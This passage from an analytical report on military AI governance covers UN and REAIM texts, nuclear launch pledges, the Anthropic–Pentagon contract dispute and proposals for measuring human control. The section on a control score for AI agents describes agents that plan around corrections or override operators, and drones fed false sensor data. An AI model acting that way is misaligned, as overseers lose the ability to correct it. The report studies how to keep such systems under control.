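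The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on responsible AI in the military domain, known as REAIM. The summits' texts are also voluntary.

| Text | Support | Notable absences | How it describes the human role |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | More than 50 states, including the United States and China | Russia, which the hosts did not invite | People remain responsible and accountable, with human oversight |
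| Political Declaration, November 2023 version | More than 50 states, led by the United States | China and Russia | Appropriate care and a responsible human chain of command |
| Seoul, September 2024 | About 60 states, including the United States | China | Appropriate human involvement, including measures on judgement and control over the use of force |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 of the 85 states attending | The United States and China | Human responsibility for AI-enabled weapons and clear chains of command |

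The drop in support at A Coruña probably had little to do with the wording on the human role. Both the United States and China had accepted human responsibility at The Hague, and the American government still uses that language at home. The United States had also accepted a text in Seoul that mentioned control. A government's political reasons for joining or avoiding a summit can therefore matter more than the wording of the text. The idea of responsible use still has the support of Britain, France, Germany and South Korea, which endorsed the A Coruña text, but no longer that of the United States and China, the two states whose military AI matters most.

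A principle of human responsibility makes it easy to demand that a military identify who authorised a strike, keep records and investigate mistakes. It is less useful for demanding precautions before the strike. If an autonomous weapon hits a bus, an army can meet its promise of responsibility by naming the commander, holding an inquiry and punishing somebody, even if it never fitted the weapon with a radio link to an operator. Accountability may make commanders more careful beforehand, but only if they expect a serious inquiry.

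Researchers have also criticised the principles as too general to test. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, argue that existing frameworks lack measures suited to how modern AI fails. For example, a targeting model trained on pictures of forests may misidentify vehicles in a desert, and nobody may notice until the model is in use. They find that attempts to define AI-powered weapons at the UN, at REAIM and in unofficial talks have struggled to produce useful standards. They propose requiring closer oversight of any system, including decision-support systems, that depends on machine learning and helps decide on or advise about lethal force, even when a person is in charge.

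Even an organisation that writes its own principles may not follow them consistently. In October 2026 a congressional watchdog reported that, according to officials, the Pentagon's AI projects do not always closely follow its guidelines. Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, notes that the projects surveyed included weapons designed to recognise targets. Adopting responsible AI as a policy is therefore weak evidence about the weapons themselves, although the finding does not show that any weapon was unlawful or beyond human control.

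### The General Assembly's separate track

The Netherlands and South Korea also took the subject to the UN General Assembly. In December 2024 the Assembly adopted their resolution on AI in the military domain by 159 votes to 2, with Russia and North Korea against. The resolution affirmed that international law applies throughout the life cycle of military AI and asked governments for their views, focusing on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons.

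That focus avoids duplicating the Geneva talks and lets governments discuss intelligence analysis and decision-support systems, which the GGE's definition excludes. Informal exchanges followed in 2026. In *AI in the Military Domain*, Vestner and Cleobury (2026) describe the UN discussions as a new forum on global governance and norms for military AI. Governments outside the convention can take part in these discussions.

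This division of labour between the General Assembly and the GGE is awkward when the same program can both advise an officer and send coordinates directly to a loitering weapon. The advisory use belongs in the General Assembly's exchanges on responsible AI in general, while sending coordinates to the weapon may fall under the GGE's "control and human judgement".

The exchanges could still be useful because they let governments compare how they train staff to question a target list, or what records they keep, without first agreeing on a treaty. But the exchanges are informal, so no government has to adopt the best practice it hears about, and Russia voted against the resolution that started the process.

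### Human control over nuclear launch decisions

Governments that resist "human control" over conventional weapons have accepted it for nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France jointly pledged to maintain human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, two months after China declined to endorse the Seoul text, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

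The nuclear case is easier because the decision is rare, the person who makes it is usually a head of state or government, and a promise to leave it to humans requires no one to give up a weapon already in service. Leaders also have a personal interest in keeping this power, and each state benefits if its rivals are less likely to launch by mistake. An autonomous weapon, by contrast, may attract a commander because it makes decisions that people are too slow or too few to make.

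The number of parties also matters. Biden and Xi only had to agree with each other on one sentence, while the GGE has to satisfy 128 governments on a long text. When the United States opened its Political Declaration to many more states, it removed the nuclear commitment in the first version. Russia has not joined either the 2022 or the 2024 statement, so agreement on the narrower concept still does not cover one of the two largest nuclear arsenals.

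The two statements also differ in scope. If warning software mistook a flock of birds for incoming missiles and showed that a president had six minutes to respond, the president might order a launch with no other information. A human would have made the decision, which is all that the Biden–Xi sentence clearly requires. The 2022 statement also covers actions that inform the decision, but it does not specify how much a person must check, or how quickly, so the president may still miss the error, like the operator who approves a strike without noticing a bus.

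American rules have become less certain since then. DiNapoli describes a 2024 White House framework that prohibited agencies from using AI to remove a human "in the loop" from actions critical to informing and executing a president's nuclear decisions. The framework accompanied a national security memorandum that Biden signed in October 2024. Trump's order of June 2026 rescinded the memorandum "and associated guidance", so the prohibition probably lapsed, although the order does not mention nuclear weapons and provides for a classified annex that could restore it. Nothing in the order suggests that the government wants a machine to launch missiles.

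Congress may write a narrower prohibition into law. The Senate committee's draft would forbid the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It omits the ban on using AI for nuclear targeting that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed in a separate bill. If the draft passes, American law will restrict AI's role in the final decision more clearly than its role in producing the information behind that decision.

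No participating government openly defends letting a machine decide to launch nuclear weapons, but the agreement is much less firm on what a leader must know, how much time the leader needs, and how anyone else could check. None of the joint statements provides for inspections. The narrower concept won agreement sooner partly because it left out these questions, which have kept the Geneva talks going.

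### More forums and more choice

A government can use several of these terms at once. The United States uses "human judgment" for autonomous weapons, "responsible AI" for the rest of its military software, and "human control" for nuclear launches. China accepts human control in Geneva and in the Biden–Xi statement, but endorsed only the first REAIM text. Britain and France can support meaningful human control, responsible AI and a nuclear pledge, none of which obliges them to give up a particular weapon.

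Some of this variety helps. A state that will not negotiate a treaty may agree to train operators, and an official who has promised a responsible chain of command at one meeting will find it harder to oppose one at the next. The core elements also recur. Testing, training and a way to deactivate a system appear in Directive 3000.09, and a responsible human chain of command appears in the Political Declaration, the A Coruña text and the GGE's report. Human Rights Watch (2018) treated "human control", "intervention" and "judgment" as different names for a principle on which virtually all states agreed.

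The terms lead to different demands. Suppose an army launches a weapon without a radio link, a road reopens during the weapon's half-hour search, and people are killed. If the army promised human judgement, an outsider can ask what the commander knew before launch. If it promised responsibility, the outsider can ask who will answer for the deaths. A promise of oversight at least requires somebody to be watching. Only a promise of control, if control includes the power to act on new information, gives the outsider a reason to object that the army bought a weapon without a radio link. Replacing control with one of the other terms therefore spreads testing, training and accountability more widely, but weakens the demand that people be able to change what a weapon does after launch.

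Governments could reduce the loss by attaching the same specific measures to whichever term they use, as the Senate committee did with "judgment". A ministry that prefers "responsibility" could still promise to stop an attack when new information makes it unlawful, and to buy weapons that allow this where feasible. Few have done so, and the choice of forums makes this easy to avoid. In Geneva, a delegation can refer questions about targeting software to the General Assembly's exchanges, and in New York it can refer questions about autonomous weapons to Geneva.

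## How technology firms accept or refuse limits on military use

A company that sells AI to an army can set limits on its use without waiting for UN talks in Geneva or New York. It can write them into a contract or into its usage policy, which lists what customers agree not to do with a product. A government that dislikes the limits can buy from another company. In 2026 the US government went further and tried to cut the AI company Anthropic off from much of its market, after Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its model for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

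### From Project Maven to "human oversight"

Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017, used AI to pick out people, vehicles and buildings in drone video. When Google employees learned in 2018 that their company was supplying some of the software, more than 3,000 of them signed a letter saying that Google should not be "in the business of war", and about a dozen resigned. The employees objected to Google doing military work at all. A rule on human control over weapons would not have stopped the project, because the software did not fire anything and analysts still looked at the images.

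That June, in response to the protest, Google announced that it would not renew the contract. It also published a set of AI principles, pledging not to build weapons or other technology whose main purpose was to injure people, though it would keep working with armed forces in other areas. Other contractors, including Palantir, kept working on Maven, so the Pentagon could still buy the technology.

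Both Google and OpenAI later loosened their rules. In January 2024 OpenAI removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy but kept a narrower ban on developing or using weapons. In February 2025 Google replaced its weapons pledge with principles that promise "appropriate human oversight" and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. It could now build a missile seeker, which the old pledge prohibited, and argue that the human oversight was appropriate.

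### What the Pentagon and Anthropic wanted

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out the history of the Anthropic dispute in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's language model, since 2024. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than its commercial one and allowed offensive cyber operations, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. With those limits in place, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

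That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up all but two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into all of the department's contracts for AI services. Any company that wanted to sell AI to the American military would have to accept that phrase, which made it what Callon calls an obligatory passage point.

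Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, negotiated by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. The Next Web (2026) reports that Michael called the proposed guardrails "just not workable" and said his department does not distinguish between defensive and offensive weapons. Amodei replied that "all lawful uses" would not prevent domestic surveillance, because American law permits some of it. On weapons, he wrote that Anthropic based its proposals on its knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and that it was not second-guessing the department's operations.

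Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei pointed out that the first threat implies the company is a danger to national security, while the second implies its product is essential. (The Defense Department now also calls itself the Department of War.) Amodei refused. Anthropic said the department's latest wording had made "virtually no progress" on either limit, according to Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon’s demands* (2026).

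The statement also defines the fully autonomous weapons that Anthropic would not support: software chooses the targets and attacks them, and no human has any place in the loop. Amodei wrote that such weapons might prove critical for national defence, but that today's leading AI systems are not reliable enough to power them, and he offered joint research to improve reliability. He supported partially autonomous weapons such as those in use in Ukraine. Anthropic's position overlaps for now with that of campaigners for meaningful human control, but the campaigners want humans to keep control however good the machines become.

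### Two courts, two answers

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and others to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from "any commercial activity" with the company. Many of Anthropic's customers also sell to the military, so the ban on contractors was an unusually literal attempt to align interests. The formal letter that followed was narrower. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive told customers that the letter affected only their use of Claude in Pentagon contracts. On the day the letter arrived, Michael was still sending draft terms and told Amodei that the two sides were "very close here".

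The Pentagon relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. In California, Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. The law in that case defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an adversary may sabotage or subvert a system. Michael had argued that Anthropic might alter Claude or switch it off during an operation, but nobody disputed Anthropic's evidence that it has no access to the model once the Pentagon has installed it. Lin concluded that officials had unlawfully punished the company for criticising them. She added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

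The federal appeals court in Washington, ruling under the other law, passed in 2018, reached the opposite result. In April it declined to suspend the designation while American forces were at war with Iran, and on 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view of the risk. He noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. He also found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not because of the company's views on regulating AI. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that she called Hegseth's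 decision "a spectacular overreach by the government" at the hearing in May.

The two courts' findings on Claude's restrictions are easier to reconcile than their conclusions. Lin found that the usage policy was purely contractual, and that Anthropic could not enforce it technically or see how the Pentagon used the model. But companies also train models to refuse some requests, and the government version of Claude keeps part of that training. Lin traced one refusal, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, to the agency's use of the ordinary commercial version. If software refuses a task in the middle of an operation, the officer using it has a practical problem whatever the contract allows. Katsas had a point about this, although such a refusal is far from sabotage.

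On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed it as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Unless the court agrees, the military and its contractors are barred from using Claude in their work together, even though Lin has ruled against the wider ban. Neither court had to decide whether Claude is fit to select targets.

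### The clauses side by side

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day of Trump's order. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists "no use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems" among the company's red lines and quotes the clause that is supposed to enforce it.

| Terms | Limit on autonomous weapons | Who decides whether a use is allowed | How the supplier could detect or stop a breach |
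|---|---|---|---|
| Google's pledge, 2018 to 2025 | No weapons whose main purpose is to injure people | Google, when it chooses its contracts | By not building the product |
| Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon | No lethal autonomous warfare | The Pentagon in daily use, with Anthropic free to object | Only through the contract, without seeing how the Pentagon uses Claude |
| The Pentagon's demand | None beyond the law | The Pentagon | No contractual ground to object to a lawful use |
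| OpenAI's contract | No independent direction of autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control | The Pentagon, which writes the policy | Its own cloud servers, monitoring software and cleared staff |

One of these companies' models could pick the targets for the weapon that searches a valley for rocket launchers. If an operator has 20 seconds to stop each strike, a human is still on the loop, and Amodei's definition does not clearly cover the weapon. If the army designs the weapon to keep operating when the enemy jams the radio, nobody can intervene, and Anthropic would refuse to allow this use. Anthropic's limit is therefore close to requiring that a human be able to abort a strike, which is one of the four readings of control that divide the parties in Geneva.

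The effect of OpenAI's clause depends on what the Pentagon requires. Read literally, the clause might never apply to a conventional weapon, because the Pentagon's policy, Directive 3000.09, requires human judgement rather than control. A court could read the clause more broadly and treat the requirement of judgement as a form of control, but the clause would still forbid only what the Pentagon already forbids itself.

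The technical limits are more useful. OpenAI supplies its models only from the cloud, and argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. That is right for a drone that must work without a radio link, but a drone with a link could receive its targets from a distant server. OpenAI also says that it can check for breaches with classifiers, which are programs that sort requests by type, and that it has full discretion over these safeguards. If that is accurate, the Pentagon accepted a supplier with more technical control over its product than Anthropic, the supplier it rejected. This suggests that the dispute with Anthropic was mainly about who has the final say under the contract, and much less about the risk of a company interfering with its software.

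### The supplier or the state

Nearly everyone in the dispute agrees that the military should run military operations. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) concedes that the department may choose its contractors and negotiate its terms. The harder question is whether a supplier may set a lasting limit on how a product is used after selling it.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI) argues that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but cannot become part of military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". Voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. An army also buys from dozens of suppliers, and its officers could not fight under different rules for each program. A company allowed to refuse autonomous weapons today could refuse air defence next year, or choose which allies to help.

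Michael gave the most worrying example, stating in a sworn declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told the department in December 2025 that it would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of its limits. An officer under missile attack cannot wait for the company to answer. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other part in operational decisions, and Amodei insists that the limits concern broad areas of use. The distinction between areas of use and operational decisions is clear for a missile seeker, which engineers design for one purpose over several years, but less clear for a general-purpose model, which a unit could connect to a drone's video feed in an afternoon.

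A supplier's best argument for limiting military use is that it knows how its product fails. If Claude mistakes a bus for a launcher in one image out of a hundred, Anthropic's engineers may notice before any commander does. If the company knows this and still sells the model for targeting, it shares the blame for what happens. Sparrow excused designers who had warned their buyers, and refusing the sale is a stronger warning. Refusal also leaves the state free to hire another supplier, as it did after Google left Project Maven.

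Reliability is a question of fact, though, and the buyer can investigate it too. Lin describes how the Pentagon and cloud companies test each Claude model before anyone uses it in operations. If those tests showed that a new model made fewer mistakes than trained soldiers, most of Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons would no longer apply. Amodei also argues that such weapons need proper oversight because they cannot be trusted to show the judgement of professional troops, and that objection would remain.

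The democratic argument is also weaker than its supporters claim. Congress has passed no general law on how much human control a weapon needs, so "any lawful use" leaves the decision to the Pentagon. A company that demands a stricter limit is therefore challenging a department's policy, which the department can rewrite without a vote, rather than a limit set by legislators. Governments should decide what their armies may do, and companies should be able to decide what they will sell. These principles conflict only when a government insists on having a particular company's product without conditions.

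### Employees and expert advisers

Employees have had less success since 2018, when Google's staff changed the company's decision on Maven. In April 2024 Google dismissed dozens of employees after sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government. In March 2026, about two weeks after OpenAI signed with the Pentagon, employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in the Washington appeals court in support of Anthropic, a competitor, as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse records. They signed in their personal capacities. The brief is a sign that many of the people who build the models may disagree with the executives who negotiate for their companies, but it did not change any company's contract.

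Companies also shape the rules as advisers. *Constructing Expertise* (2023), by Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss, examines how firms come to count as experts on military AI in the European Union, partly through official invitations to advise and partly through less direct routes. In 2018 the EU's foreign policy chief, Federica Mogherini, set up a Global Tech Panel of company leaders, which discussed autonomous weapons with ministers. The European Commission's group of 52 AI experts, many of them from industry, mostly covered civilian technology. One member, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, had helped to draft "red lines" for uses that Europe should never allow, including lethal autonomous weapons. He complained in 2019 that industry representatives had insisted on removing the term "red lines". The published guidelines instead listed such weapons under "critical concerns". The EU's AI Act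 later excluded systems built exclusively for military purposes, so no binding European rule took the place of the proposed ban on these weapons.

Officials have good reason to ask companies for advice, since few other people have trained a large model or seen one fail. But these companies also want to sell their products, and an adviser who softens a prohibition into a concern may be protecting a future customer. According to OpenAI, the Pentagon similarly plans a working group of AI companies, cloud providers and its own officials, which OpenAI will join. OpenAI, which has accepted "all lawful purposes", will then help advise on how the military uses AI, while Anthropic, which raised the objection about reliability, may not take part.

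### Can a contract settle what diplomacy left open?

OpenAI told the public that its contract refers to the laws and policies on autonomous weapons "as they exist today", so the Pentagon would have to follow them even if they changed. Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, disagreed after reading the published clause. "All lawful purposes" normally means whatever is lawful when the customer uses the product, and the sentence on human control refers to department policy without giving a date. The next sentence cites the January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, but it is about testing, and they read it as a description of the directive rather than a promise. Lawyers who want to fix the rules at the time of signing can write a "freezing clause", as they do in some international investment agreements, but the published text doesn't contain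 one.

Howard and Versweyveld also cite Supreme Court cases, which help their argument less. In 1871 a railway settled an injury claim by giving a couple free travel for life. Congress banned free passes in 1906, and the court refused to enforce the agreement. The case shows that a contract cannot authorise what a later law forbids. OpenAI's critics fear the reverse, that the Pentagon will relax its policy. Keeping a stricter limit would then break no law, and a customer can agree not to do something legal, as the Pentagon did while it used Claude under Anthropic's two limits. The precedents therefore do not rule out a lasting limit, although the government might be able to escape one by other means. The main difficulty is the wording, and Howard and Versweyveld are convincing on that point.

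This began to matter in practice in June, when Trump ordered an update of the directive. If the new version drops the requirement for human judgement, OpenAI's clause will probably not replace it, and the company would have to rely on its servers and its staff.

A better clause would describe conduct, for example by requiring an operator to approve each target or forbidding the Pentagon to connect the model to any weapon that keeps attacking after it loses its radio link. It could also give the supplier records to check. Two parties can agree on such a clause far more easily than 128 governments can, but their agreement would define control only for one company's model and only while the contract lasted. The Pentagon could also avoid the clause by buying another model. Anthropic, whose limit had a fairly clear meaning, lost the Pentagon as a customer.

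OpenAI's looser wording follows the law as it changes, so its limits can also become stricter, an advantage that its critics overlook. If Congress requires operators to be able to take manual control, as the Senate committee's draft would, or if the United States joins an instrument that requires human control, the Pentagon will have to apply the new rule to OpenAI's models, with no need to renegotiate. The clause leaves the meaning of human control to legislators and diplomats, who have not yet agreed on one.

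## Turning human control into design requirements and tests

Engineers have to decide what an operator sees, what the operator can change and how long that takes, even if legislators and diplomats have not agreed on what human control means. These decisions can settle what the term means more firmly than a diplomatic text does. If a ministry requires that operators have at least 15 seconds to stop a strike, a weapon that gives them 10 fails its acceptance test, however its maker defines "control". Since 2018, philosophers, engineers and military researchers have tried to turn human control into such requirements, but they have tested very few of them.

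### Tracking and tracing

Much of this work starts from *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, two philosophers at Delft University of Technology. They agree with Article 36 that a person who presses a button without understanding what is going on is not really in control.

Their account adapts "guidance control", an idea from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On this view, people are responsible for an action when it comes from a mechanism that is their own and that responds to reasons, even if the action also has ordinary physical causes. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this to actions that people carry out through machines, so handing over a task does not automatically end anybody's responsibility. They set two necessary conditions:

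- Tracking: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it.
- Tracing: people can always trace an outcome back to at least one human, somewhere in the chain of design and operation, who properly understands the system and its moral significance.

*Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) explains tracking with a thermometer, whose mercury responds to a room's temperature but not its humidity. Similarly, a weapon tracks a commander's reasons if its behavior changes when those reasons require it. Suppose the commander of the half-hour valley search wants to destroy rocket launchers without killing civilians, and a bus stops next to a launcher.

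| What happens | Tracking | Tracing |
|---|---|---|
| The weapon recognises the bus and holds fire, as the commander knew from training that it would | Passes | Passes |
| The weapon recognises the bus and holds fire, but neither the commander nor its makers understand how it tells vehicles apart | Passes | Fails |
| The weapon cannot recognise buses and fires, and the commander knew of this weakness and took the risk | Fails | Passes |
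| The weapon cannot recognise buses and fires, and nobody had ever tested it near civilian vehicles | Fails | Fails |

In the third case, an army can name someone to answer for the deaths, but the weapon did not do what the commander had reason to want. Tracing therefore covers most of what is needed to close Sparrow's responsibility gap, and tracking adds a requirement for how the weapon itself behaves.

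Neither condition requires a radio link or an operator's approval. The philosopher Nathan Wood (2026) recounts that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven nevertheless concluded that autonomous weapons would fail the tracking condition, because they could not follow the reasoning that international law requires or adjust to the morally relevant features of their surroundings. That conclusion depends on what machines can do, so it weakens as they improve. A campaigner who adopts this account has to accept that a more capable weapon might be under better control even when nobody is supervising it.

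The account also needed more work before designers could use it. To help them apply it, Veluwenkamp's *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (2022) first resolved an ambiguity in the account. In *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio worked on turning the tracking condition into requirements for cars that switch between manual and automated driving.

### Four properties and 24 drivers

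Cavalcante Siebert's group, which included van den Hoven as well as engineers, computer scientists and designers, proposed four properties that a system under meaningful human control should have:

1. People have defined the situations in which the system may operate, including the moral limits, and the system stays within them. A hammer can injure somebody, but its proper use is for nails.
2. The people and the machine have compatible pictures of the task, of each other's abilities and of who is in charge.
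3. Nobody has more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability.
4. People who make morally important decisions about the system know at the time that they are responsible, and others can later find the decisions that led to any outcome.

The third property is the most useful for weapons. An operator who has one second to stop a strike has the authority to do so but not the ability, and so should not bear responsibility. Military researchers call such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The fourth property would require records of decisions made during design and in battle.

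The group arrived at the properties by brainstorming and illustrated them with automated cars and software that screens job applicants. The properties don't include a threshold for passing a system. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues say that checking whether a system stays within its moral limits doesn't give a yes-or-no answer, and that those limits will remain blurred because people disagree about morality.

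Another Delft team (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) has since tested the properties with 24 drivers in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*. The drivers used a simulator with a virtual-reality headset and a steering wheel that could push back. The car travelled at a fixed 50 kilometres an hour and repeatedly overtook slower traffic. In each automated trial, it steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, as if it had failed to detect the rider, and hit the motorcycle unless the driver intervened.

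Each driver completed four trials in each of two modes. In one mode, the driver and the automation both applied force to the wheel continuously. In the other, the automation gave way completely when the driver pushed hard enough, and gradually took over again after the driver had eased off for a second. After each trial, the drivers rated statements from 1 to 10, for example that they had enough control or that the car understood their intentions.

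The more the driver and the automation worked against each other on the steering wheel, the less drivers felt that the car understood them. Drivers also commented that they felt less in control when the car resisted them and more in control when it gently guided them in the direction they wanted to go. This result is useful because a machine can measure force on a steering wheel during operation but cannot directly measure understanding.

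The experiment is far from a test of weapons. The drivers were students and researchers at the university, aged 23 to 36, and George and colleagues treat the results as preliminary evidence for their method. Their questions covered three of the four properties, omitting the moral limits. The questions also measured how much control people felt they had, which can differ from how much they actually had, as when an operator feels fully in control of a weapon that is about to hit the wrong vehicle.

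### Dutch teams and NATO's blank spaces

In *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023), van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues at TNO, a Dutch research organisation that works for the armed forces, propose a division of labour in which humans make all moral decisions, meaning those that affect human values such as safety, privacy or physical integrity. Under this division, a machine may carry out a moral decision only after a person has made it.

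Van Diggelen and colleagues test this rule on three weapons. A guided torpedo only carries out a decision that people made before it left the ship. A naval mine that explodes when it recognises a certain type of ship by its sound is harder to classify, and an unmanned vessel that attacks whatever it identifies as a threat is harder still. The rule therefore helps least with the weapons that governments argue about most. The researchers concede that nobody can draw the boundary clearly, and leave it to experts to judge how much freedom a machine has in interpreting its orders.

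The TNO researchers' distinction between prior and real-time control is more practical. People have time to think before a mission, but they know more about what is happening during it, when they may have only seconds to decide. The researchers would therefore make as many moral decisions as possible beforehand and keep real-time control for late adjustments. They applied some of their methods with military users, though in a case study of soldiers and robots doing search and rescue, not an attack.

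NATO researchers have come closer to writing a specification. In *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, Boardman and McNeish describe a NATO group's four-year study of the subject. The group's working description is that people can make informed choices in time to influence an AI system, to achieve an effect they want or prevent one they do not. It rests on six dimensions: freedom of choice, ability to affect the system, time, understanding of the situation, understanding of the system, and ability to predict its behavior.

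The group drafted sample requirements for each dimension. Under one of them, a system "SHALL" provide "[sufficient time]" for a trained person to understand the situation, predict the system's behaviour, decide and act. The square brackets mark a value that each project must supply, so there is no general agreement on how much time is sufficient. Brackets in the Geneva negotiating texts similarly mark disputed wording.

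A project could set the missing value by experiment. Suppose testers show trained operators a launcher with a bus next to it, and nine in ten notice the bus and stop the strike within 15 seconds. The ministry can then require 15 seconds and reject a weapon that allows only one. But it would also be accepting that one operator in ten fails to stop the strike in time, and whether that failure rate is acceptable can't be settled by experiment. Another requirement, the ability to constrain a system's effects by "one or more" of time, area and permitted behaviour, is easy to meet as drafted. A weapon with a time limit but no limit on area would pass.

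The group's final report is *Human Systems Integration for Meaningful Human Control Over AI-Based Systems*, from NATO's research organisation, the STO. It identifies 17 possible methods for ensuring control, from design guidelines to metrics, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *NATO report on human control in military AI*. A 2024 NATO symposium on the subject nevertheless ended with a call for "robust evaluation metrics", according to the STO. One paper for the symposium, *Team Metrics* (2024), covers several people controlling several drones. It calls for measures of coordination and readiness across the whole team, because measuring each person separately would miss failures between operators.

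*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) instead estimates how far the human causes the outcome. If an operator approves all 100 of a program's suggestions, and the program alone would have made the same 100 strikes, the operator has contributed nothing. This helps expose an operator who only rubber-stamps, but an operator who approves all 100 suggestions because they are correct also counts as contributing nothing. On this measure, human involvement tends to become less meaningful as the machine improves, whereas under the tracking condition a better machine can mean more control.

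### A control score for AI agents

The most mathematical proposal concerns AI agents, language-model programs that take instructions in ordinary language, make plans and use tools. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) identifies six ways people can lose control of such agents and assigns each a measure between 0 and 1.

| What can go wrong | How the measure is calculated | Alert below |
|---|---|---|
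| The agent misreads an instruction | 1 − average distance between the intended and actual meaning of test instructions | 0.7 |
| It accepts a correction but plans around it | (actual change in behaviour ÷ intended change) ÷ target, up to 1 | 0.6 |
| It trusts its own evidence over the operator's | 1 − (largest gap between their confidence levels ÷ largest gap allowed) | 0.6 |
| Its small steps add up to something irreversible | 1 − (irreversibility used so far ÷ the commander's budget) | 0.3 |
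| The operator's picture of it goes out of date | 1 − (time since the last confirmed update ÷ longest time allowed) | 0.5 |
| Agents in a group stop responding | Agents that respond and behave coherently ÷ all agents | 0.7 |

The overall Control Quality Score is the lowest of the six, so high scores on the other five cannot offset a low one. Above 0.8, the mission continues normally. Between 0.6 and 0.8, people check the agents more often, and between 0.4 and 0.6 the agents may take only reversible actions. Below 0.4 they need authorisation for each action, and below 0.2 they stop acting autonomously. Software outside the agents enforces these limits, so the agents' own reasoning cannot override them.

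Sahoo illustrates the score with eight surveillance drones watching a river crossing. The score starts at 0.92. After 23 minutes, an enemy feeds in false sensor data about a valuable target, three drones accept it, and the score drops to 0.64. The commander tells the drones to ignore the target, but one of them shifts only 40 percent of its sensor time elsewhere. The score falls to 0.58, and the drones may then take only reversible actions. The commander resets that drone's belief state, which raises the score to 0.71, and it recovers to 0.86 by minute 45.

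The arithmetic is inconsistent. The measure of irreversibility is 0.71 after the reset and can only fall as the mission goes on, because it subtracts a running total. The overall score cannot exceed its lowest component, so it could reach 0.86 only if the commander more than doubled the budget, which the scenario does not mention. For the correction measure, Sahoo divides the drone's 0.4 by a target of 0.6 at the low point to get 0.67, but the other figures imply a target of 1. With a target of 1 throughout, the score would have dropped to 0.40, on the border of the level at which drones need permission for everything.

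Correcting the spreadsheet would fix the second error, but the first points to a design flaw. A commander can raise the control score by permitting the drones to take more irreversible actions. The belief measure has a similar flaw, because it rewards agreement with the operator even when the operator is wrong. If an agent correctly sees a bus and the commander is sure that the road is empty, the score falls. The agent must show its evidence, but if the commander still overrules it, it must defer unless a built-in safety constraint forbids this. Such obedience conflicts with the Delft requirement that a system respond to the facts around it.

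The drones and the mission are invented, and Sahoo acknowledges that the measures still need calibrating. An enemy could also lower the score on purpose to make the drones stop working. The proposal is still useful because, unlike the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", it is specific enough for a reader to find its mistakes.

### Which human, over what, and when

Article 36 wanted commanders and operators to control each attack. As researchers made the idea more technical, they changed who has control, over what, and when.

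| Proposal | Which human | Control over what | When | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking and tracing | At least one person in the chain of design and operation | Whether the system responds to moral reasons | From design to use | Philosophical argument |
| Four properties | Designers, users and managers | People, machines and their organisation together | Whole life cycle | Examples of cars and hiring |
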